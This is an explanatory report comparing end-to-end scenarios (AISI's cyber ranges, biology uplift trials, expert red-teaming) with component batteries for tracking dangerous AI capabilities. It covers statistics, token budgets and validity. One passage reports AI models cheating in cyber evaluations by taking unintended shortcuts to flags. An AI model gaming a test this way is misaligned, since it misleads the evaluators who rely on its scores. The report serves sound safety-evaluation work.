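# Measuring change in dangerous AI capabilities: end-to-end scenarios compared with component batteries

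## What are the two designs, and what makes two results comparable?

AI developers and government institutes test new AI models for dangerous capabilities, or abilities that people could misuse to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. The results influence whether a company releases a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare also needs to know how fast these abilities are growing and which developers' models have them, so it must be able to compare results.

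Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities in two ways. A component battery is a set of many separate tasks, each testing one skill that a harmful operation would need. An end-to-end scenario is one long test that simulates a harmful operation from first step to final objective. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023, runs both, often on the same models. Most public evidence about the two designs comes from cyber and software testing. There are also some question sets and uplift trials in biology. Uplift trials compare people working with an AI model to people working without it.

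### What AISI's battery contains

AISI calls its battery the narrow cyber suite. It consists of capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), a format borrowed from security competitions. Each task is a self-contained exercise in which the agent must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. There is no partial credit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reused AISI's data on 71 of these tasks and recorded only whether each attempt captured the flag.

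According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the full suite has 96 tasks covering skills such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacking web applications, and cryptography. AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would need. For comparisons with older models it uses a subset of 70 tasks, of which 43 are in the two easiest tiers: 18 for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, and 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field. Another 19 are for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 are for experts with more than ten.

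Each task also has an estimate of how long it would take a human expert. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Evaluators use these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a stated probability. They fit a curve to the model's success rate, which tends to fall as tasks get longer, and find the length at which the curve crosses the chosen probability, such as 80%. Time horizons are expressed in minutes or hours, which are more intuitive than the percentage of tasks completed, but AISI calls them inexact predictors because models fail some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

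### What the ranges contain

AISI uses cyber ranges for its end-to-end scenarios. These are simulated computer networks in which an AI agent attempts a multi-step attack. Experts build the machines, services and vulnerabilities and arrange them into a chain. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in.

The range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets. It has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking sensitive data out of a protected internal database, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all of them. "Cooling Tower" has seven steps and simulates an attack on industrial control equipment (operational technology). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* mentions that this range also contains ordinary IT systems, which the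 agent has to deal with.

Most models would score zero on a range if only complete attacks counted. Evaluators therefore report a milestone score, the number of a scenario's steps completed, usually averaged over several attempts. This differs from a battery's average because the tasks in a battery are independent. A model that fails one task can still pass the next, whereas an agent that stalls at step 11 of a chain never gets to try step 12. The agent may lack the skill for that step, or it may have the skill but fail to keep track of a long operation, and AISI concedes that it cannot tell which from the record of steps alone. AISI fits its time-horizon trends to the battery and not to the ranges, partly because there are only two ranges, compared with dozens of tasks in the battery.

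The two designs overlap somewhat. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, is a battery of 41 tasks, each built on a real vulnerability in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. But each task also has its own small milestone score, which records how far a model gets, from reaching the flawed code to taking control of the program. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used both ExploitBench and "The Last Ones".

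### Two comparisons

People want two kinds of comparison from these tests. The first follows successive models over time. For example, McFadyen and colleagues ran three consecutive releases from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five non-cyber benchmarks, keeping everything but the model fixed. The second compares models from different developers at one point in time, as the joint assessment did when it tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, against leading American models.

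Comparisons over time are difficult because the tasks can become too easy, their details can leak, or the evaluator can replace them or change the conditions. Comparisons between developers can use the same test on the same day, but the models come with different safeguards and hosting arrangements. For the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI / CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models so that refusals would not lower their scores, and ran only a selection of tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

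Some findings depend on both comparisons. AISI, for example, estimates how many months open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) lag behind the best closed ones. It first matches models from different developers by score, then calculates the time between their release dates. An error in either comparison would carry over into the estimated lag.

### What a fair comparison needs

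Two models' success rates are hard to compare if one model faced harder tasks. The simplest remedy is to keep the tasks fixed, which is the purpose of AISI's 70-task subset. When tasks have to change, evaluators can use linking, which places results from different task sets on one scale. This requires an anchor, either a task kept in both the old and new test or a model run on both. UK AISI / CAISI combine several benchmarks using a method inspired by item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. On their scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and the higher-scoring model's odds are 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance.

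Keeping the tasks fixed carries a risk of contamination, which is a model's exposure to a test's content or solution before or during the test. A leaked task no longer tests the same thing, even if its wording hasn't changed.

Scoring has to match as well. The average of ten attempts and the best of ten attempts are different quantities, and it is not always clear which one a chart shows. A model may also get the flag by a shortcut the test's designers did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can count such successes or exclude them, but they have to apply the same rule to both models.

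The protocol is the set of conditions for a test: token budget, tools, feedback, number of attempts and scoring. The token budget is the maximum amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses tools through a scaffold (or harness), the software that runs it as an agent. Feedback can be as little as telling the model whether its last answer was right. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, evaluators limit tokens, steps, time or money to keep tests affordable and comparable. But a limit only helps comparison if readers know what it was. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the benchmarks they studied, including developers' own reports and public leaderboards. They found no token budget in 42 of them and no number of attempts per task in 34.

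Suppose an evaluator has a battery of 100 tasks, and a model can solve 60 of them, 35 quickly and 25 only after long work. In spring the evaluator allows 2 million tokens per attempt. The model solves the 35, runs out of budget on the 25, and scores 35%. By autumn the evaluator has raised the budget to 50 million tokens, and the developer is selling the same model under a new name. It now scores 60%. A plot of the two scores over time would appear to show a steep rise in capability, although the model's parameters have not changed.

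AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's time horizon on the narrow suite rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when only the token budget was raised, from 2.5 million to 50 million.

Even an identical, fully stated protocol does not ensure equal elicitation, which is the work done to get a model to show the most it can do on a test. AISI notes that a pass rate alone does not show whether further engineering would let the model solve more tasks. A bug in the test setup can also lower the score, and a scaffold tuned over months on one company's models may work poorly with another company's. McFadyen and colleagues ran all six models of their main experiment in one simple scaffold, and they say that this kind of comparability does not guarantee full elicitation. AISI did no model-specific tuning in its open-weight comparison and thinks it probably underestimated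 those models slightly. Evaluators can defend giving every model the same setup or giving each model its own best setup, but a table that mixes the two is hard to defend.

Finally, the scores must stay away from the floor and the ceiling, because two models that both fail every task, or both pass nearly every task, look equally capable. A test is saturated when the strongest models score too close to its ceiling for it to separate them, which happens well before 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds of success, as does a rise from 33% to 50%, but on a battery of 70 tasks the rise from 98% to 99% is less than one task.

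These conditions can conflict. AISI limits its narrow suite to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons. Without the cap, AISI says, success rates would be too high to calculate any horizon. The cap makes horizons measurable and comparable across models, but it also makes them understate what the models can do. That seems reasonable for measuring a trend, but it would be a poor choice for finding out the worst a model could do today.

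### Comparability and validity

*Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed framework for documenting AI evaluations, lists several ways a well-designed test can still mislead. Its results may depend on arbitrary choices, its tasks may have leaked, or it may not measure what its makers claim. The first two problems make results hard to compare, while the third is a lack of validity.

The distinction between validity and reliability comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. In the definitions that *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) takes from that field, an evaluation is valid if it properly measures a capability, and reliable if its measurements are replicable and consistent. Comparability is closely related to reliability but extends across models and dates. Comparable results aren't necessarily valid, because a benchmark can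 reproduce the same score while leaving out much of what it ought to cover, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out. For example, a battery of cryptography puzzles, with fixed tasks and a fixed protocol, might show a smooth upward trend while the real growth in attack capability came from elsewhere, perhaps from agents getting better at recovering from their mistakes over a long session.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) breaks validity into kinds of evidence, and the two designs perform differently on them. One kind, content validity, concerns whether a test covers the full scope of an ability or only the part that is easy to measure. A battery does not test whether a model can chain skills together. AISI writes that even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, while a real attack strings together dozens of steps across many machines. A range does test chaining, but only on a single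 network with a path to the goal that its builders deliberately included. AISI's ranges also lack active defenders and impose no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI does not claim that a model able to finish one could attack a well-defended system. Failures need the same caution. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview first failed to complete "Cooling Tower", it had got stuck in the IT sections, so AISI did not treat the result as proof of weakness against industrial equipment.

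Another kind of evidence, criterion validity, would require the scores to correlate with an outside measure of the ability. For dangerous capabilities, the natural outside measure is success in real attacks, which evaluators cannot stage and seldom get to observe model by model. They can still look for convergent evidence, which is agreement between tests of related things, and AISI's results allow this because it runs a battery and ranges on the same models. Such agreement is limited evidence, though. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares results across 56 benchmarks and 53 models, observes that few if any benchmarks have passed a test of construct validity (whether they capture the ability they claim to), so a new test may agree with an old one that is itself invalid.

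A test may still track change without being fully valid. *EvalSafetyGap* allows that a benchmark may respond usefully to a meaningful intervention even when it is a bad general label for a capability. A battery with narrow coverage could likewise be good at detecting progress. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) keep benchmarks for tracking progress and add long, messy real-world tasks, which researchers judge by studying a few runs closely. In their first case, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which it did with one avoidable human intervention. One such result can't establish a trend, but it is direct evidence about publishing an app because the test was the real task.

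## Can an end-to-end scenario be run again on a later model?

The difficulty of repeating an end-to-end scenario on a later model depends mostly on whether people take part. A cyber range is software, so its owner can restart it for each new model. An uplift trial needs new volunteers each time, because those who took part before are no longer novices. In an expert red-team exercise, specialists question a model for days and then judge how much it would help an attacker, so the result depends on who the specialists are and what they have seen before.

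### Automated ranges

A range can be reused on later models. By April 2026, AISI had run nine models on "The Last Ones", from OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The nine models did not get the same number of runs or the same token limits, though. Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and five up to 100 million, while GPT-5.3-Codex had ten up to 10 million and five up to 100 million. The two oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, each had ten runs of up to 10 million tokens.

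AISI deals with this by plotting steps completed against tokens spent, with a dashed line at 10 million tokens, where the sample sizes drop. All nine models can be compared up to that line. Only seven continue past it, and the oldest of them came out in September 2025, so the comparison at 100 million tokens covers little more than half a year of releases. AISI's averages of 22 steps for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6 come from the same number of runs and the same token budget, but it would be wrong to compare either with GPT-4o's average at 10 million tokens, since a larger budget alone can raise a score.

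The obvious remedy is to rerun the old models, but ten runs at 100 million tokens each use up to a billion tokens for one model on one scenario. The same billion would cover 400 attempts at AISI's capture-the-flag tasks at 2.5 million tokens each, or more than five passes through the 70-task subset. The reruns also have to happen while the old models are still available. AISI's battery isn't fully consistent either, since AISI cut the number of runs per task from ten to five starting with GPT-5. But on the two easier tiers, AISI has kept the token budget at 2.5 million for every model since GPT-3.5 Turbo, in a series that goes back to November 2022.

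Biology also has automated scenarios. Anthropic's "long-form virology tasks" test whether an agent can complete the design and planning stages of acquiring a virus, entirely on a computer. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards), Anthropic reported a score of 0.83 on the first of two such tasks. Opus 4.5 later scored 0.845, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic states in the Mythos Preview card that it had not modified the tests for that run. Comparing these scores takes some care, because Anthropic reports the highest result across several versions of each model, and that result tends to rise with the number of versions tested.

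Problems with automated tests can also end a series. Anthropic used a set of short computational-biology tasks on its models from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6, but dropped them for Mythos Preview because of concerns about the task specifications and the scoring software.

### Why a second human trial is a different experiment

The largest public uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory illustrates what a repeat would have to reproduce. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants used harmless materials to work on five laboratory tasks that together model producing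 a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The preregistered primary endpoint was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no sign of uplift, but with nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Other measures favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that participants did the tasks separately and never joined them into one workflow, so even this trial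 is not fully end to end.

A laboratory repeating the trial with a newer model would need new participants, because the first group has had eight weeks of practice. Randomisation makes groups alike on average only within a single trial, so the new volunteers might differ from the first, who were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields. The new volunteers would also probably be better at using AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of AI training, and they expect novices to get more out of these models as they become familiar with them. A better result in the second trial could therefore come from the model, the users or both.

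The comparison group is even harder to reproduce. In 2025 the researchers had to use firewalls to keep AI away from it, including the AI summaries that now appear above search results. Four of the group's 76 participants still reported occasional use of AI tools, although excluding them changed none of the conclusions. A later trial could block AI again, but it would then be comparing the model with a version of the internet that fewer and fewer people use. If it instead allowed whatever tools had become ordinary, its comparison group would have better tools than the first one had. Even with AI blocked, the rest of the web would still change. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and its content changes every month.

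The AI group's tools changed even during the trial. Participants could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the researchers added new models as they came out. They added GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The result therefore reflects a changing mix of models and can't be plotted as the score of any one of them.

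The researchers also changed the pass marks. On the second day they added an easier qualifying standard for the first task because few people were passing. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, they lowered the threshold for virus production because they could supply only small amounts of material. Both changes seem sensible, and a repeat could adopt the amended rules from the start. But its participants would then face slightly different conditions, from the first day, than those in the original trial.

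A trial can also take so long that a newer model appears before the results do. The trial by Hong and colleagues began with Claude Opus 4 and ended on 22 August 2025. By the time they published it on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had published the system card for Opus 4.6. Developers face a similar problem before release. Anthropic ran the uplift trials for Opus 4.6 on an earlier snapshot because such trials take longer than automated tests, and relied on the automated tests to show that the snapshot was comparable to the finished model.

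### When volunteers refuse to work without AI

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tried to repeat a human trial and has described what went wrong. The trial tested how AI affects the time taken by ordinary software work, which METR studies because faster programming could speed up AI research. In the first experiment, between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

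The second experiment began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The estimates went from a slowdown to a speedup within a year. Partly from talking to developers, METR thinks they probably have become faster, but it regards the data as only very weak evidence of how much.

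The main problem was that developers did not want to give up their AI tools. More of them than before declined to take part, because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI would have made the most difference, and METR believes its estimate is probably too low.

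METR caused some of the recruitment problem itself by cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR described the method as "now unreliable" in its *Progress Report* (2026).

This bias distorts a trend more than ordinary noise does. As the tools improve, more people refuse to work without them, so the underestimate grows along with the effect METR is trying to measure. METR has proposed shorter, better-paid experiments, which might persuade more people to comply, and fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also help with withheld tasks, but METR expects this to deter more developers and detect effects less reliably. Any of these changes could produce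 a sound new estimate, but it would be hard to combine with the first two into a trend.

It isn't clear how far this applies to biology. Hong and colleagues randomised people rather than tasks, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks best suited to AI, but the study excluded anyone who refused to be randomised. Undergraduates in 2025 may not have minded eight weeks without AI as much as professional programmers did, but later students who have learned biology with AI might mind as much.

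### Trials that Anthropic has repeated

Few developers have published a human uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Anthropic has since repeated one trial several times. Biologists with PhD-level training write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, with or without a Claude model, and graders score it against a rubric designed by the consulting firm Deloitte. The rubric includes 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the procedure. The trial tests planning on paper, and Anthropic warns that a good protocol may not reliably predict success in a laboratory.

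The table combines data from the system cards for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and the next two models in the series. A dash means the trial's write-up gives no figure.

| Model used by the assisted group | Days allowed | Mean score | Ratio to comparison group | Mean critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
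| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.668, later 0.61 | 1.97 | 5.8, later 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | – | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | – | – | 4.3 |

The raw results broadly improve with later models, except that Opus 4.6 users scored lower and made more critical failures than Opus 4.5 users. Anthropic suggests that different conditions may explain some of this, since the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four. But according to the Mythos Preview card, both groups had 16 hours to complete the task, which makes the difference in days a weaker explanation. The Opus 4.6 participants may have been less able, or the model may have been worse at this task.

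Opus 4.5 also has two different average scores: 0.668 in its own card and 0.61 in the next, with no explanation for the change. Regrading is one possible reason. Anthropic has reported regraded results for an earlier trial, in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, giving Sonnet 3.7's uplift under an updated Deloitte rubric. An advantage of written submissions is that evaluators can keep them and mark them again under a new rubric. Scores from before and after the change can then still be compared, if evaluators also publish the new scores for the old groups.

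Anthropic's threshold for alarm has also changed. For Opus 4.5, it considered an average below 4.5 critical failures an important signal. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts and concluding that this better represented the obstacles to carrying out a protocol. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 is below the first threshold but well above the second. The change doesn't affect the scores themselves, but anyone following only whether models passed or failed would miss that the threshold had moved.

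### Can the ratio carry a trend?

If raw scores depend on the deadline, the graders and the participants, it might be better to track the ratio of each assisted group's score to that of its own comparison group. Anthropic used this ratio for Opus 4.5 because the comparison group had four days instead of two and scored higher than the earlier one.

Dividing each assisted score by its ratio gives comparison scores of about 0.31 in the Sonnet 3.7 trial, 0.27 for Opus 4 and 0.34 for Opus 4.5. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the assisted score rose by 34%, but the ratio rose by only 8% because the comparison group's score rose too. If the extra time helped both groups in the same proportion, the ratio correctly excludes that effect.

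Between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, by contrast, the ratio rose more than the assisted score (38% compared with 24%), because the second comparison group did worse than the first. Anthropic doesn't explain why. Its groups in the later trials had about ten people, so the difference could be chance, in which case dividing by the comparison score would have added an error to the trend. The restated score for Opus 4.5 shows how sensitive the ratio is. If the comparison score stayed at 0.34, the restated assisted score of 0.61 gives a ratio of 1.80, slightly below Opus 4's 1.82, and the improvement disappears. However, the comparison score may have been restated too.

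A ratio also has an upper limit when scores have a maximum. In the weapon-acquisition trial, the comparison group averaged 25%, Sonnet 4's users 42% and Opus 4's users 63%. Anthropic reports these results as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53. An assisted group with perfect scores would have reached a ratio of 4. Anthropic had named an uplift of 5 as one sign of significant additional risk, with a raw score of 0.8 as an alternative. If the uplift of 5 meant a ratio of average scores, no model could have reached it in that trial.

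The most serious problem is that the comparison group's tools improve between trials. In a hypothetical first trial, people with only the internet score 0.30 and people with a new model score 0.60, a ratio of 2. Two years later, search engines include a capable AI, so the comparison group scores 0.45, while the group with the latest model scores 0.75. The ratio has fallen to 1.67, even though the latest model's users scored higher than the first model's users did.

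Whether that fall is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Anthropic compares its models with the internet because it is the most easily accessible alternative, and today's internet is a reasonable baseline for deciding how much danger one more release would add. Measuring how capability has grown requires a fixed baseline. The card for Opus 4.6 states that Anthropic measures success relative to the tools available in 2023, when it first published its safety policy. That baseline would be fixed, but a new trial can't give its volunteers the internet as it was in 2023.

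So the ratio can correct for changes that affect both groups alike, such as a longer deadline or a stricter grader, but not for a better-equipped comparison group. When the groups are small, it also adds random variation from a second sample. It would be more reliable to test the old and new models together, with fresh participants assigned at random to one or the other. Anthropic did something close to this in its weapon-acquisition trial, where Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 shared a comparison group, although the trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one. In the virology trial, Anthropic seems to have reused an old group. The Mythos Preview card shows Opus 4.6 users beside Mythos Preview users, but the Opus 4.6 average of 6.6 critical failures is the same as in the previous card.

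Another option is to test the model without human participants. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also had the model write five protocols on its own as an agent, and graded them by the same rubric. They averaged 4.0 critical failures, compared with 4.3 for protocols written by people using the model. Five runs is a small sample, and a person still has to do the physical work in a laboratory. But for a written task, each new model could attempt the same assignment as an agent without any recruitment, much as models do on a cyber range.

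### Exercises judged by expert red teams

Red-team exercises are the hardest to repeat because the experts decide what to ask as they go along. For Opus 4, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience tested the model for three days and wrote a report on whether releasing it would increase risk, without using a fixed threshold. Anthropic worked with one expert for two days on the more advanced part of its Opus 4.5 assessment, but used a panel of more than a dozen for Opus 4.6. A difference between those assessments could easily be due to the change of experts.

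Written conclusions also make small changes hard to see. In the cards for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic summarises its experts' general opinion in almost identical sentences, saying that the model speeds up research and helps with brainstorming but does not consistently produce new scientific insights. Both statements may well be true, but a reader cannot tell from them how far apart the two models are.

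For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added numerical ratings. Experts used written descriptions of each level to rate the model's uplift from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3. The median uplift rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. The scale can be used again, but parts of it refer to things that change, such as what a simple web search finds. One expert warned that the model may seem most helpful where users know least, because they can't spot its mistakes there. A panel with different specialities might therefore rate the same model differently.

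These judgments matter more as models approach the level that would require stricter safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The best evidence of change from the exercise on Mythos Preview came from experts who had also tested Opus 4.6. They noticed that the newer model was better at using tools and at chemistry, and two of them raised their feasibility scores for the same scenario. Keeping the experts and the scenario the same removes much of the difficulty of comparing models, although experts may do better the second time they work through a scenario, whichever model they use. A stricter version would have each expert test both models in random order, without knowing which was newer.

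## How large a change can each design detect?

An AI model's results vary from one attempt to the next, so two equally capable models can get different scores on the same test. An evaluator can conclude that capability has changed only when the difference between two scores is larger than chance would usually produce. AISI usually runs each new model on a cyber range ten times, which is enough to detect only a very large change in how often models finish it. A battery of about 70 tasks can detect a much smaller change using a similar number of tokens, although it measures something different.

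### Results on AISI's ranges

The table lists results on AISI's two ranges in the order they appeared. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and a developer may give evaluators more than one. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Average steps on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | "The Last Ones" finished | "Cooling Tower" finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 | never |
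| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 1, 2 or 3 of 10 | never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | – |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | – |

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones". In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had finished both ranges, and noted that capability can jump between versions of the same model without a new release.

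GPT-5.5 has three different reported results on the same range. OpenAI's system card says the model finished one of AISI's ten attempts. About a week later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* both reported two in ten. AISI's post in May reported three in ten and gave no reason for the change. AISI may have tested a different version of the model. Before the release it had access to two checkpoints, one of which refused fewer cyber requests, and The Decoder describes a chart of AISI's results that labels the model "GPT-5.5-Cyber". If AISI made new attempts, chance could also explain the difference, since a model with a 20% chance of finishing each attempt would finish one, two or three out of ten about 77% of the time.

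### What ten attempts can show

The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and the first one finished it in three of ten. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would split the nine completions at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.37). Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference statistically significant. To reach that threshold after a model that finished three of ten attempts, the next model would have to finish nine of ten, because eight gives a p of 0.07.

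The two ranges together give somewhat stronger evidence. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", an exact test that combines both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. The newer checkpoint is probably better, but these results are not conclusive.

Suppose two models' true completion rates are 30% and 60%. By the standard approximation, an evaluator needs about 42 attempts per model for an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power). At 100 million tokens each, that is up to 4.2 billion tokens per model. Fisher's test is stricter and requires about 49 attempts. With ten attempts per model, it has 80% power only if the true rate rises from 30% to about 95%.

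Forty-two attempts may be affordable. According to AISI, a 100-million-token attempt costs roughly $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, so 42 would cost about $3,600. Time may be the bigger problem. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that evaluations are getting longer while rapid release cycles leave less time to run them.

### Why more attempts do not replace more scenarios

More attempts at "The Last Ones" would give a more precise completion rate for "The Last Ones". If that network is all the evaluator wants to know about, more attempts solve the problem. But evaluators usually want to know about attacks on corporate networks in general, or about cyberattacks of many kinds, and each range is then one example from a large set of possible scenarios. A model's average over the scenarios has a variance of:

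(between-scenario variance) / S + (run variance) / (S × R)

S is the number of scenarios and R is the number of runs on each. The between-scenario variance measures how much the model's true success rate differs across scenarios, and the run variance measures how much its results differ between attempts at the same scenario. Extra runs on each scenario reduce only the run variance term.

Suppose a model's true completion rates average 45% and have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across possible scenarios. The variance between scenarios is then 0.09, and the average variance between runs of the same scenario is about 0.16. Two scenarios with ten runs each give a standard error of about 23 points. Running each scenario 100 times lowers it only to 21 points, while spreading the original 20 runs over 20 scenarios lowers it to 11.

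When two models attempt the same scenarios, some of this error cancels because both face the same difficulty. The remaining error comes from variation across scenarios in how much the newer model improved. For example, it might have become much better at attacking office networks and no better at attacking industrial ones. With two ranges, an evaluator has only two measurements of the improvement and cannot estimate that variation well.

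AISI's battery results show the same effect in real data. OpenAI's card gives AISI's scores on expert-level tasks as 66.7% ± 15.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 52.4% ± 19.2 points for GPT-5.4. These percentages would fit 21 tasks with five attempts each, or 105 attempts per model. If all 105 were independent, the 95% margins would be about 9 and 10 points. Assuming the card also uses 95% margins, the reported margins are nearly twice as wide. This is because a model tends to pass or fail all its attempts at the same task, so repeating a task adds much less information than trying a new one.

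This also explains why AISI considers two ranges too few for estimating time horizons. A time-horizon curve has at least two parameters, its position and its steepness. With only two ranges, a curve could pass exactly through both points, leaving no way to check whether it fits. AISI estimates the uncertainty of its horizons by randomly resampling tasks and runs from its data 1,000 times and recalculating. With two ranges, half of those resamples would contain the same range twice.

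By July 2026 AISI was referring to "our other cyber ranges", so the number has grown, but it still regarded comparisons on ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on its larger battery. OpenAI has come closer to a battery of scenarios, with 15 simulated networks. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of them, and GPT-5.5 passed the same 11 and three more. Even this is weak evidence of a general improvement, because if the models were equally good, three differences would all favour the same model a quarter of the time.

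### The same calculation for a battery

For the corresponding calculation, suppose that two models attempt the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in the data that McFadyen and colleagues reused. An evaluator can compare the models' results task by task. Tasks that both models solve, or that neither solves, don't show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the tasks that exactly one model solves.

The same net gain is weaker evidence when the newer model also fails more tasks that the older model solved. If the newer model gains eight tasks and loses none, the p-value is about 0.008. If it gains 12 and loses four, the net gain is still eight, but the p-value is about 0.08.

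The size of change that 71 tasks can detect depends on some assumptions:

- Each task counts as solved or unsolved for each model. McFadyen and colleagues use a suitable rule, counting a task as "unlocked" when at least two of five attempts succeed.
- The newer model fails 5% of the tasks, three or four of them, that the older model solved.
- The tasks are independent, so success on one does not make success on another more likely once the models' general ability is taken into account.
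- The older model leaves enough tasks unsolved for a newer one to show its improvement.

Under these assumptions, the battery has 80% power to detect a true rise of about 17 percentage points, or 12 tasks. An exact version of the test needs a slightly larger rise. The smallest detectable rise is 11 points if the newer model loses no tasks and 21 points if it loses 10%. The independence assumption is the most doubtful, because several tasks may depend on the same skill. If the 71 tasks are equivalent to only 40 independent ones, the smallest detectable rise is about 26 points.

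With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks use about as many tokens as ten attempts at "The Last Ones". With that many tokens, the battery can detect a rise of 17 points in its score, while the range needs a rise of about 65 points in its completion rate. The battery loses this efficiency advantage when the limit is 50 million tokens, as it was in the data of McFadyen and colleagues, because it could then use almost 18 billion tokens, although many attempts would end early.

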